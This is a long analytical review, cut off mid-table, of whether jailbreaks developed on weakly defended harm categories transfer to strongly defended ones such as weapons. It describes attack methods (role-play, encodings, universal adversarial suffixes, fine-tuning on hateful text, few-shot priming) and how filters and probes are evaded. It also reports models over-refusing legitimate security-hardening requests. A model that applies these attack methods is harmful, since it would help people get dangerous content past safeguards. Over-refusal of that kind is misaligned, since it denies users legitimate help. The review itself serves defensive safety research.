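# Do weak spots in one harm category give attackers leverage over safety in others?

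## What it would mean for one weak category to endanger another

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse harmful requests. This training works better for some subjects than others, so a model that is hard to trick into giving advice on chemical weapons can still be easy to trick into writing hateful text about a religious minority. Such gaps are common. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put plainly worded requests to eight models and got unsafe answers to 17.7% of those about hate, compared with 3.7% of those about chemical, nuclear and other indiscriminate weapons.

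A developer with limited time might accept weaker refusals for hate speech than for weapons, because a hateful paragraph does less damage than a working method for making nerve gas. That decision is sound only if the two defences are independent. If breaking the hate speech refusals makes it easier to break the weapons refusals, then the hate speech refusals are also part of the weapons defence, and the developer has put too little work into them.

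### Harm categories and their uneven protection

A *harm category* is a class of harmful request that a developer or a benchmark (a standard test) treats as a unit, such as hate, fraud or biological weapons. AI companies set categories in their usage policies, and benchmark makers draw up their own. *AILuminate* (2025), from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academics, defines twelve, which an open working group settled by consensus. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) merges the policies of five large companies into sixteen categories. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has 44.

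Harm categories are conventions that researchers adjust to fit their data, so any claim that one category endangers another depends on how the categories are defined. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) merged weapons into violence, and self-harm into hate speech, because the smaller categories held too few examples. Under that scheme, an attack that spread from hate speech to self-harm would stay within a single category.

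The obvious reason for uneven protection is severity, since developers work hardest on what could kill people. The results in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) fit this explanation. Under its attacks, 67% of requests for terrorist content stayed blocked, compared with 12% of requests for malicious software.

The amount of training data probably matters too. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, found strong protection for racial and religious groups but much weaker protection against abuse aimed at disabled people, and suggests gaps in the training data as the cause. But the amount of data cannot be the only factor. *SORRY-Bench* found fraud heavily over-represented in ten earlier safety datasets, yet in one set of requests in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the model answered 69% of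 those involving fraud and other non-violent crime, the highest rate of any category.

Vague boundaries between harmful and legitimate requests may explain some of the rest. Almost nobody has an innocent need for a nerve agent recipe, but a persuasive letter asking for money may be a scam or a charity appeal. When developers train a model hard to refuse requests in a category like fraud, it also refuses honest users. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused 43.8% of legitimate requests for help with hardening a computer system against attack, and none of the requests for help with reading logs, which look less like hacking.

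### Jailbreaks and how researchers score them

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model comply with a request it would refuse if asked plainly. Maple and colleagues keep the harm and the attack apart: the harm category describes the outcome, the attack describes the mechanism (role-play, say, or an encoding), and in principle anyone can try any mechanism on any category. Two rates then describe how a model does:

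- *baseline unsafe rate* = unsafe answers to plainly worded harmful requests ÷ all such requests
- *attack success rate* = unsafe answers when a given attack is applied ÷ all requests attacked

An attack success rate means little without a baseline, because some of the "successes" would have happened without the attack. The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published rates often mix results from single attempts with the best result of many. If an attack works on 5% of tries and the tries are independent, it has about a 92% chance of working at least once in fifty tries.

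*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early account of why jailbreaks work on so many subjects at once, and proposed two causes. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, so an attacker can write a request that pits those other goals against refusing. The second is *mismatched generalisation*, which occurs because safety training is narrower than general training. The model may be able to read a request in an unusual encoding or a rare language that resembles nothing in its safety training.

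Neither cause depends on the subject of the request, so one would expect attacks built on them to work across subjects. Wei and colleagues tested this on two 2023 models, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, with 32 requests chosen to cover 17 kinds of harm. With their best combination of techniques, GPT-4 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 3% when they were worded plainly. The combination did about as well (93%) on 317 other requests that they had not looked at while designing it. Such an attack is a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack that works on most requests in a stated set. The set must be specified each time, because an attack may be universal across all categories or only within biological weapons.

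Generality also helps the defender. Wei and colleagues found that role-play attacks that worked on GPT-4 failed on essentially every request to Claude v1.3, apparently because Anthropic had trained against that type of attack. Other types still worked.

### Three kinds of protection

Refusal training is what most people have in mind when they speak of a model's safety. It is largely a *shared layer*, a protection that covers all categories at once, because it gives the model a general tendency to refuse. (Only largely: if it were perfectly shared, the rates for hate and weapons would not differ so much.)

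Separate filters are additional models or detectors that check the request, the answer or the main model's internal activity. A filter can be a shared layer that screens for every harm on a list, or a *category-specific layer*, such as the filters that some laboratories run only for biological and chemical weapons content. With a filter in place, an attacker must get past it and also get a harmful answer from the main model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it does both.

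If refusals failed on 20% of attacks, the filter missed 10%, and the two kinds of failure were independent, 2% of attacks would get past both. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* gives a reason to expect more than that. Pooled over four filters, the flagging rate in every harm category was 1.13 to 1.88 times as high for requests the model had refused as for those it had answered.

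Removing knowledge is category-specific because the developer has to choose which knowledge to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training could withstand. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and combined filtering with periodically training the model to be worse at predicting medical text. At about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million words or word-pieces of medical text to restore the model to the level of an unfiltered one. The attacker needed only 0.10 million after filtering alone, and 0.15 million after filtering followed by a standard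 "unlearning" method. These are still small amounts of text, and the models are small too.

Hate cannot have this protection, or not in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering training data does not reliably suppress toxic text or the willingness to comply with harmful requests. They guess that filtering works for precise facts that occur in few documents, and fails for propensities that a model can pick up from almost any text. Refusals, a dedicated filter and missing knowledge may therefore all protect a weapons category, while only refusals and perhaps a general filter protect hate. An attacker who gets past the protections on hate has beaten only those that the two categories share.

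### Three things called transfer

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreaking method as a procedure that takes a model, a set of requests and a judge of success, and produces attacks. An attack may be tested on a different model or different requests from those used to build it, and "transfer" can mean either change.

Much of the literature uses "transfer" to mean that an attack built against one model also works on another. Success rates can fall steeply when attacks are carried over this way. The most effective attack that Chu and colleagues tested succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 2 when they built it against that model, and on 21% when they built it against Vicuna and then used it on Llama 2. An attack can also transfer between requests of the same kind on a single model, as when an attack tuned on ten fraud requests also works on an eleventh. *Transfer across categories*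 means that an attack found on a *source category* (say, hate) also works on a *target category* (say, weapons) in the same model. Only this kind of transfer bears on whether a weak category endangers a strong one.

Transfer between harm categories is easy to confuse with transfer between models or between goals. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) lists transfer "between models" and "between goals" as separate properties, but a new goal may or may not fall in a new category. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports transfer rates by category, often above 60% for hacking and violence and generally lower for fraud. These rates measure transfer from large models to small ones, so they don't show whether an attack that works for hacking also works for fraud.

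### Reading a transfer matrix

A *transfer matrix* has source categories as rows, target categories as columns and attack success rates in the cells. Here is an invented one, in per cent:

| Attack found on | Tried on hate | Tried on fraud | Tried on weapons | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 82 | 61 | 19 | 54 |
| Fraud | 78 | 66 | 21 | 55 |
| Weapons | 80 | 62 | 26 | 56 |
| Column average | 80 | 63 | 22 | 55 |

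Success falls from 82% to 19% along the top row mostly because weapons is a hard target. Even attacks found on weapons itself succeed only 26% of the time, and attacks found on hate keep nearly three quarters of that success rate. In this example, success hardly depends on which category the attack was found on. The row averages differ by two points and the column averages by 58, and about 99% of the variation in the nine cells (measured as squared distance from the overall average) lies between columns.

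The baseline also matters. If plainly worded weapons requests already drew unsafe answers 4% of the time, the attacks found on hate raised that rate by 15 percentage points, and those found on weapons raised it by 22.

A single row of results can't separate the effect of the source category from that of the target category. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) ran this kind of experiment with a defence instead of an attack, deriving the defence from one of five categories and testing it on the other four. With the defence derived from self-harm, the attack success rate was 3.8% for animal harm and 24.6% for financial harm. Those two numbers alone don't show whether self-harm is a poor source for defending against financial harm, or whether financial harm is hard to defend against whichever category the defence comes from.

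### The leverage test

Transfer is about whether an attack works. An attacker also cares what it cost. *Leverage* is a reduction in the total effort needed to break the target category because the attacker worked on a weaker category first. Fix a level of success that counts as breaking a category, for instance unsafe answers to half the requests, and a unit of cost such as hours, queries or money. Leverage then exists when

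cost of breaking the weak category + remaining cost of breaking the strong one < cost of attacking the strong one directly

Suppose an attacker needs 100 hours to break the weapons category directly and 10 hours to break the hate category. If experience from breaking hate cuts the weapons work to 60 hours, the two attacks take 70 hours in total, and the attacker saves 30. If it cuts the weapons work only to 95 hours, the total is 105. Some of the experience still transferred, but attacking weapons directly would have been 5 hours faster.

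*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey of machine learning methods that train a system on easier tasks before a hard one, distinguishes evaluations that count the time spent on the easier tasks from evaluations that ignore it. The leverage test resembles the first kind, because it counts the effort spent on the weak category. For some attackers, only the remaining effort matters, such as a swindler who wanted the fraud material anyway or someone who reuses a published attack. A study that counts only the remaining effort should state that its claim is about a particular attacker.

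An attack that works in every category may not be evidence of leverage, even if someone finds it while working on hate and then uses it successfully on weapons. A flaw in a layer that all categories share can be found from any of them, so the same search carried out on weapons might have found the same attack with the same effort. In that case, strengthening the hate refusals would not make the weapons category any safer, since the attacker would start from fraud or from weapons instead. To show leverage, an experimenter would have to give two attackers equal resources, let one spend everything on the strong category and the other begin on the weak one, and compare what they achieve on the strong one. Even a full transfer matrix does not show how much effort the first attacker would need.

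### How leverage could arise

Attacking the weak category first helps an attacker only if it provides something that is harder to get, or unavailable, in the strong one. This could plausibly happen in four ways.

*Reusing an attack.* The attacker develops a method on hate requests, then uses it on a weapons request. This could save time because developing a method can take far longer than using it. Chu and colleagues timed one method in which the attacker trains a second model to write the attacks. It took about 1,324 minutes for 160 requests, and only about 40 of those minutes were spent writing the attacks. It is unclear whether development is any easier on hate than on weapons. It might be if the provider suspends accounts that keep asking about weapons.

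An attacker can fill the prompt with sample exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern. A weak category makes these samples easy to get from the model itself. But the attacker could also write them by hand or get them from another model with no safeguards, in which case the attack doesn't depend on the weak category.

*Altering the weights.* The attacker needs a downloadable model, or a service that lets customers train one further. With that access they could train directly on weapons material, so the case for leverage depends on the price of data. Hateful text is free, but good weapons data is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for a fairly harmless research dataset and tests about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security. If training on hateful text makes the model less likely to refuse harmful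 requests in general, and the model already has the weapons knowledge, the attacker avoids that expense. If the developer has removed the knowledge, the attacker gains little from weaker refusals.

A weakly defended category could let attackers learn from feedback, because it gives partial answers they can build on, whereas a flat refusal gives them almost no information about how to improve the next attempt. This may be the most natural argument for leverage, but it needs evidence that attackers do learn this way. In the work on Gemini's monitors, several rounds of adapting an attack did no better than repeating the first round the same number of times, so the gain in that set-up came from more tries.

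## The MLCommons benchmark: what attacks do to the gap between strong and weak categories

A model may be harder to trick about weapons than about hate because weapons have some protection of their own, or because the same general habit of refusing is stronger there. In the first case, weapons should remain much harder than hate under a general-purpose jailbreak, while in the second, a jailbreak that defeats the habit should remove most of the difference. The benchmark that Maple and colleagues published in October 2026 is relevant because they tested the same models on the same requests with and without attacks.

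### How the benchmark works

The tests covered eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, and no closed commercial systems. Three of the models are small, and the five larger ones include DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

The test has 264 requests, 24 in each of eleven harm categories. Each model gets every request in plain words and in versions rewritten using known types of jailbreak, such as role-play or encoding. Each attack is a single text message. The researchers built twelve attacks but left one out of the analysis because their automated judge could not handle it.

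The judge, a group of language models, scores an answer on two scales. *Enablement* is how much the answer helps someone do the harmful thing. *Legitimisation* is how far it treats the harm as acceptable, which includes complying as though the request were routine. In nine of the categories, the top score on either scale makes an answer unsafe, so an answer about weapons with no technical content can still be unsafe because it endorses an attack. For privacy and sexual content, only the enablement score counts.

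None of the attacks has a source category, because the researchers chose each attack's settings by what worked best on about 15 practice requests, roughly one per category. The benchmark therefore gives the column averages of the transfer matrix but no rows. It can show how hard each category is to break, but not whether an attacker gains by starting with an easy one.

### The results by category

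These are the percentages of unsafe answers across all eight models, with the best-defended category first:

| Harm category | Plain requests | Under attack | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | +9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | +9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | +11.59 |
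| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | +8.29 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | +1.99 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | +8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | +2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
| All categories | 11.08 | 18.65 | +7.57 |

The gap between the best and worst categories shrinks from 18.75 points with plain requests to 7.88 points under attack. Hate is 14 points worse than weapons with plain requests and 4 points worse under attack. Violent crimes and weapons, the two categories that the models refused most reliably, also lost the most points under attack.

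Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks disguise the request so that the model no longer recognises it. On that view, the best-defended categories lose most because the model was refusing more of those requests to begin with. They add that a category with a high starting rate of unsafe answers has less room to get worse. That can't explain much here, since even the rate for sexual content could have risen by another 80 points. The net loss is about 15% of the initially safe answers for weapons and 5% for hate.

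The categories keep some of their original order under attack. The correlation between their rates before and under attack is about 0.5, and a category that starts one point better than another ends, on average, about 0.2 points better. Child sexual exploitation is the third safest category before attack and the safest under attack. At face value, then, attacks remove most, but not all, of the stronger categories' extra protection.

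### Could the judge have produced this?

An automated judge can miss an unsafe answer or flag a safe one as unsafe. Maple and colleagues report that theirs missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones.

The second number can't be right for the benchmark. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report 37.9% of answers as unsafe even if all of them were safe, but the benchmark's overall rate under attack is 18.65%. The researchers don't say which answers they used to measure the errors. The only human-labelled set they describe has 859 answers to jailbreak prompts, drawn from 15 requests, ten attacks and twelve models, so the error rates most likely come from there. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and one person labelled the rest. That set may have had fewer flat refusals, which are easy to judge, than the benchmark.

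The judge flagged three of 192 answers to plain requests about violent crimes, so at most 1.56% of those answers were false alarms. False alarms could be far more common under attack, because the answers include stories, codes and odd formats. For child sexual exploitation, the judge flagged 14.78% of answers under attack, so false alarms in that category can't exceed that share.

Suppose that the judge raises no false alarms on plain requests, raises them at one fixed rate in all categories under attack, and always catches 83.6% of unsafe answers. The true rates, in per cent, would then be:

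| Condition | Weapons | Hate | Best category | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 4.4 | 21.2 | 1.9 | 24.3 |
| Attack, no false alarms | 21.4 | 26.1 | 17.7 | 27.1 |
| Attack, 10% false alarms | 10.7 | 16.0 | 6.5 | 17.2 |
| Attack, 14% false alarms | 5.5 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 12.4 |

The gap between the best and worst categories falls from about 22 points to between 9 and 11, whichever attack row is right. A shared baseline rate of false alarms raises the figures for every category together, so it has little effect on the differences between them. But it greatly affects the estimate of how much protection the weapons category lost, which could be anywhere from 1 to 17 points.

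The bottom row is hard to believe because it implies that jailbreaks halved the overall rate of unsafe answers, from about 13% to 7%. Something nearer the middle row seems more plausible, with safety on weapons getting clearly worse but staying better than safety on hate. All of this assumes that false alarms are equally common in every category. If the judge flags harmless fiction about murder as unsafe more often than harmless fiction about copyright, jailbreaks would appear to weaken safety on violent crimes more than they do.

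### Averages over very different models

Attacks affected the eight models differently. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. GPT-OSS 120B got worse by only 3.3 points. The three small models got worse by about 21 points on average, enough to account for the whole overall increase, while the five large models together barely changed.

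One of the small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped generate the prompts for one attack, and the researchers had used it when choosing attack settings. They acknowledge that this may make the model's result look worse than it should.

A large model might do better under attack because it recognises the form of a jailbreak and refuses whatever the subject. It might also fail to understand a scrambled request and give a harmless answer by accident. Either would shrink the distance between categories without anyone getting past the protection on weapons. Here is an invented example with one small and one large model, in per cent unsafe:

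| Model | Weapons, plain | Hate, plain | Weapons, attacked | Hate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 14 | 36 | 44 |
| Large | 1 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 17.5 | 18 | 22 |

The averages are close to the real ones for weapons and hate, and the gap between the two categories shrinks from 14 points to 4. Yet neither model has lost its extra protection on weapons relative to hate. The small model is 8 points safer on weapons than on hate both before and after the attack, and the attack fails completely on the large model.

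Maple and colleagues withhold their results for each model in each category, partly because they can't yet give proper margins of error. They also withhold the results for each attack in each category. Role-play and templates got unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time, and the other types did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. A real attacker would drop the less effective ones. If the strong attacks even out the differences between categories and the weak ones don't, or the reverse, the average across all attacks won't show it.

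*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the benchmark, which tested a broader set of models and gave a more uniform result. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, 35 of 39 text models got lower safety grades under attack, and the average safety score fell by 19.81 points. But the models, requests and attacks were different, and the average drop doesn't show whether strong categories lose more than weak ones.

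### Which requests made it into the test

The selection of requests also affects the gap. Maple and colleagues tried about 12,000 requests on twelve models and kept only those that at least two models answered unsafely. They ranked those by how many models answered safely and took the top 75 in each category. Two people chose the final 24.

The first step removes the weapons requests that practically every model refuses, and the second removes the hate requests that most models answer. Both make the categories more alike, so the gap for ordinary requests is probably wider than 18.75 points. The weapons requests in the test are ones that some models already answered, or that the judge thought they had answered. An attack that works on those might not work on a request for a complete method of making a nerve agent, so the benchmark provides the weakest evidence about the requests that developers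 worry about most.

### Studies in which strong categories stay strong

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* reports an August 2026 experiment that found a large gap under attack. The researchers ran one automated attack on Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, with 520 harmful requests under each of six conditions. One condition had no special instructions, and each of the others began with a short description of a personality for the model to adopt, such as conscientious or anxious. They counted a request as blocked only if the attack failed in all six.

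By that standard, 67% of requests for terrorist content stayed blocked, compared with 60% of requests about child endangerment and only 12% of those for malicious software. There were only 12 terrorism requests and 10 about child endangerment, against 162 for malicious software. With so few requests, the true figure for terrorism could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 86%. The range for malicious software is 8% to 18%, so the difference between these two categories is unlikely to be chance if the requests are reasonably independent of each other.

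In the main experiments, which used a smaller set of 50 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers to plainly worded requests. No gap between categories was visible before the attack, but a wide one appeared after it, the opposite of the MLCommons pattern. When a model refuses every plain request, the test can't distinguish categories that would fail under a weak attack from those that would hold, so plain refusal rates are a poor guide to how much work an attacker will need. The experiments tested only one attack on one old model, so they can't show that strong categories usually hold up, but they do show that an attack doesn't always make strong categories as unsafe as weak ones.

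Child protection was the safest category under attack in the benchmark and one of the two most often blocked in this test. The evidence on weapons and terrorism is less consistent.

Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) used much finer categories in *LJ-Bench*, writing 630 questions about 76 types of crime. They took 41 types from chapters of California law and the other 35, such as phishing and hacking, from earlier jailbreak benchmarks. They tested 16 models with up to ten prompting methods, including asking the question plainly. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (useless to a criminal) to 5 (detailed and specific help).

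Under the strongest attacks, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until it works, Google's and OpenAI's models scored 4.5 or more for crimes against people, property, society and animals, with one exception at 4.2. The scale stops at 5, so the categories could look level even if differences remained. The scores also don't show how many rewrites each crime took, which is what an attacker would care about.

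With weaker attacks the groups did differ, but which group was weakest depended on the model. Google's Gemini models were usually worst on property crimes. The most vulnerable open models were worst on crimes against people and property. The paper's abstract identifies crimes against society as the weak point, but its detailed results mostly don't support that. The groups are also a poor measure of severity, since "society" includes genocide and terrorism as well as illegal lotteries.

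The individual crime types are more informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, scored an average of 5 under three attacks on questions about false imprisonment and human trafficking. Those are grave crimes, so severity alone doesn't guarantee strong protection. Tseng and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks had no questions about human trafficking or embezzlement, which was also a weak spot. Developers may have trained less on subjects that benchmarks didn't test. If so, a category can be strong on familiar requests but weak on a related crime that it also covers.

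*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the largest gap. On one model, finding a jailbreak took about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. This is a roughly thirtyfold difference in effort, which is what the leverage test measures. The talk attributes this kind of stronger protection to developers' investment, for instance in separate filters.

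Closed models can also do much better on weapons than the MLCommons panel did. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. The requests and attacks differed from the benchmark's, so these figures aren't directly comparable with its 17.85%. They are still a reason not to assume that attacks narrow the gap between categories in heavily defended commercial systems as they did in the benchmark.

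### Predicting one category from another

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (May 2026) found a different kind of link between categories. The study tested whether a model's behaviour in one category predicts how easily attacks succeed on it in others. The researchers collected answers from 82 models and used 79 of those models for the predictions.

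They first sent every model the same 70 attack prompts from one category, such as adult content. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers with similar meanings. They measured the distance between two models as the root-mean-square difference between those lists, and used these distances to draw a map on which models that behave alike are close together. To predict a model's attack success rate in another category, such as hacking, they averaged the hacking rates of its five nearest neighbours on the map.

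This beat guessing the average for all models, whichever category the prompts came from. In most cases it also beat guessing from the average of other models by the same developer. Prompts from the adult content category gave the best predictions.

This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that a weakness in adult content endangers the other categories. A developer that spends little on safety training tends to produce a model that is weak on both adult content and hacking. An attacker who gets adult content out of that model has learned that it may be weak on hacking too, but hasn't changed how it responds to hacking requests.

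Suppose three models have attack success rates of 10%, 40% and 80% on hate, and 1%, 8% and 20% on weapons. The rates are almost perfectly correlated, but that could be true whether every attack found on hate also works on weapons or none does. To find out, someone would have to find an attack that works on hate and try it on weapons in the same model. Testing for leverage would also require measuring the effort involved.

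A control experiment makes the leverage reading even less likely. When the researchers repeated the exercise with harmless prompts, those prompts predicted attack success about as well as the typical harmful category did. The researchers think the map reflects a model's general behaviour rather than its particular weak points. The maps also vary somewhat by subject, since categories with similar wording produced similar maps (a correlation of 0.65).

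The general behaviour can also vary within one model. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 4B a hundred different sets of standing instructions, and its overall attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. The instructions probably changed something that many categories share. But because the researchers varied the instructions, the experiment doesn't test whether breaking one category weakens the others.

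An attacker who can choose among models could still use the correlation. Asking each model a few questions would help find the one with the weakest safeguards, and the attacker could then focus on getting weapons information from it. This saves effort, but it doesn't depend on a weak category, because harmless questions help find that model nearly as well. Stronger refusals for hate or adult content would therefore not remove the advantage.

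## Universal triggers: attack strings found on one category and tried on others

The MLCommons benchmark shows how hard each harm category is to break, but its attacks have no source category. To fill in the rows of a transfer matrix, researchers need attacks that they can develop on one request and move unchanged to another, such as *adversarial suffixes*. An adversarial suffix, also called a trigger, is a short string, usually gibberish, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request to make the model answer it. A researcher can take a suffix developed on a request about fraud, attach it to one about weapons, and see whether it still works.

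A program finds the attack string by making small changes to it and keeping those that make the model more likely to start its answer by agreeing to help. The search uses the model's internal calculations, so attackers usually run it on open-weight models. They can search for a string that works on one request or on several.

### From images to language models

The idea of universal triggers comes from image recognition, where researchers had found that a small change to a picture can make a model misclassify it. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described a universal version, a single change that works on arbitrary pictures. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) treats universal jailbreaks as a particularly potent attack of the same kind.

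In 2019, Wallace and colleagues published a way to search for strings that make a language model produce a chosen output. Zou and colleagues adapted it in 2023 to models with refusal training. The suffixes they found using 25 harmful requests also worked on many requests not used in the search. Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment in 2025 with 388 unseen requests and got similar results on four older open models.

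The search hadn't used those requests, but it had often used others on the same subjects. Meade and colleagues point out that 25 requests in the original collection contain the word "bomb". A suffix could therefore do well on unseen requests even if it worked only in the category it was found on.

### The AnchorRep matrix

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, September 2026) reports a category-by-category test in an appendix. The paper is mainly about a defence against suffixes that attackers carry from one model to another. The researchers took 15 suffixes built for requests in five harm categories and tried each on 29 other requests. The target was Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023.

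These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded on the undefended model:

| Suffix found on | Chemical/biological | Cybercrime | Illegal activity | Harassment | "Harmful" | Misinformation | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical/biological | 48 | 38 | 54 | 53 | 67 | 67 | 49.4 |
| Cybercrime | 33 | 48 | 79 | 60 | 33 | 100 | 56.3 |
| Illegal activity | 43 | 39 | 78 | 45 | 50 | 100 | 54.3 |
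| "Harmful" | 33 | 38 | 71 | 53 | 33 | 100 | 50.6 |
| Misinformation | 21 | 29 | 56 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 41.4 |

Overall, 51.3% of attempts succeeded. Wertheizer and colleagues point out that suffixes found on cybercrime succeeded in 79% of attempts on illegal activity and 100% on misinformation, but only 48% on cybercrime itself. Suffixes often worked better on other categories than on the one they came from. The researchers conclude that a suffix carries a general signal to comply, not one specific to its original category.

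The appendix doesn't give the number of requests in each column, but the percentages imply these counts: seven for chemical and biological harm, seven for cybercrime, five for harassment, eight for illegal activity, and one each for "harmful" and misinformation. They add up to 29 and reproduce every row average. So the 100% for cybercrime suffixes on misinformation comes from three suffixes and a single request.

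That request was probably unusually easy. In a larger test in the same paper, the researchers exchanged suffixes among five models, and only 2.6% of 425 attempts on misinformation succeeded, compared with 6.8% of 250 attempts on chemical and biological harm. They checked those successes by hand. For the matrix, they describe only automated scoring, which they corrected elsewhere because it sometimes flagged harmless answers. The appendix also doesn't report how Mistral responded to the 29 requests without a suffix, so it might have answered some of them anyway.

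### Source difficulty and target difficulty

The 79% and 48% figures are in the same row, so comparing them shows only that illegal activity is easier to break than cybercrime. Any effect of the source category would appear as a difference between figures in the same column.

For the three categories that are both a source and a well-sampled target, the comparison looks like this:

| Target category | Suffixes from the same category | Suffixes from other categories |
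|---|---|---|
| Chemical/biological | 48% (10 of 21) | 35% (29 of 84) |
| Cybercrime | 48% (10 of 21) | 37% (31 of 84) |
| Illegal activity | 78% (25 of 32) | 66% (58 of 88) |

Suffixes did 11 to 13 points better in the category they were found on. Only three or four suffixes came from each of these categories, so the advantage could be chance, but a real advantage is at least as plausible as none. Suffixes found on other categories had 72% to 84% of the success rate of those found on the target category, so most of the effect transferred.

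The target category mattered much more than the category the attack string was found on. For the four target categories with at least five requests, the overall success rate ranged from 37% for chemical and biological harm to 69% for illegal activity. About 72% of the variation among those 20 cells is between target categories (columns), and about 8% is between the categories the strings were found on (rows).

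Even the small differences between rows may have little to do with categories. The most effective suffix, found on a request about attacking a database, worked on 27 of the 29 targets. Without it, the average for cybercrime suffixes would fall from 56% to 38%, and cybercrime would go from the best source category to the worst. The suffixes also came from searches on five different models, only one of which was Mistral, so a weak row might reflect a poor match between models.

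None of these results suggests that attackers do better by developing suffixes on a weakly defended category. Against chemical and biological requests, suffixes found on misinformation did worst, at 21%, while those found on chemical and biological requests did best, at 48%. There were only two misinformation suffixes, so the gap might not hold in a bigger test, but it is some evidence against leverage.

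Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality*, found a similar pattern with nine categories on Llama 2 7B. Strings from every source category worked poorly on hate and self-harm, even strings developed on those two categories, while strings from nearly all sources worked on financial, property and cyber crime. Strings developed on hate worked better on financial crime than on hate because financial crime was an easier target, so the source category was not decisive.

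Hate was one of the strongest categories on that model, but one of the weakest in the MLCommons benchmark. Which categories are weak depends on the model, so an attacker can't assume that hate will be one of them.

### Do similar requests share suffixes?

Categories are a crude measure of how alike two requests are. A request to forge a cheque may be more like one about tax evasion than like another request in its own category. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured the similarity between individual requests instead.

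Researchers built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, giving 10,000 suffixes per model, on four open models with between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters. Pairing each suffix with the other 99 requests gave 990,000 combinations per model. They then used a regression to test whether a suffix was more likely to work on a request that resembled the one it was built for.

A suffix was more likely to succeed when the requests were more similar, but the effect was usually small. When a separate language model judged similarity, a one-standard-deviation increase multiplied the odds of success by between 1.04 and 1.25. The effect was larger when the researchers measured similarity using the attacked model's internal representation of the requests, with the multiplier reaching about 1.9 on two models. Even then, similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Adding the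 identity of the request and the suffix raised this to between 61% and 79%.

Some requests are easy for many suffixes to break, and some suffixes work on many requests. A suffix can even fail on the request it was built for and succeed on others. The AnchorRep experiments also hint at this. Three suffixes that scored poorly in their own searches worked on 71.3% of attempts, compared with 46.3% for the other twelve. Wertheizer and colleagues think a long search may fit a suffix too closely to its original request. Three suffixes are very weak evidence for that, especially since one of them was the exceptional suffix that worked on 27 targets.

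The findings of Ball and colleagues fit a pattern in which attacks work slightly better on the category they were developed on, as in the AnchorRep matrix, rather than one in which each category has a separate defense that requires its own attack.

### Categories that the search never used

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis from ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) tested whether a suffix developed on several categories also works on categories not used in the search. For each of three small open models, Akar developed one suffix on 20 requests from four categories, then tried it on 20 new requests from the same categories and 20 from four different ones.

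| Model | Requests used in the search | New requests, same categories | New requests, unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
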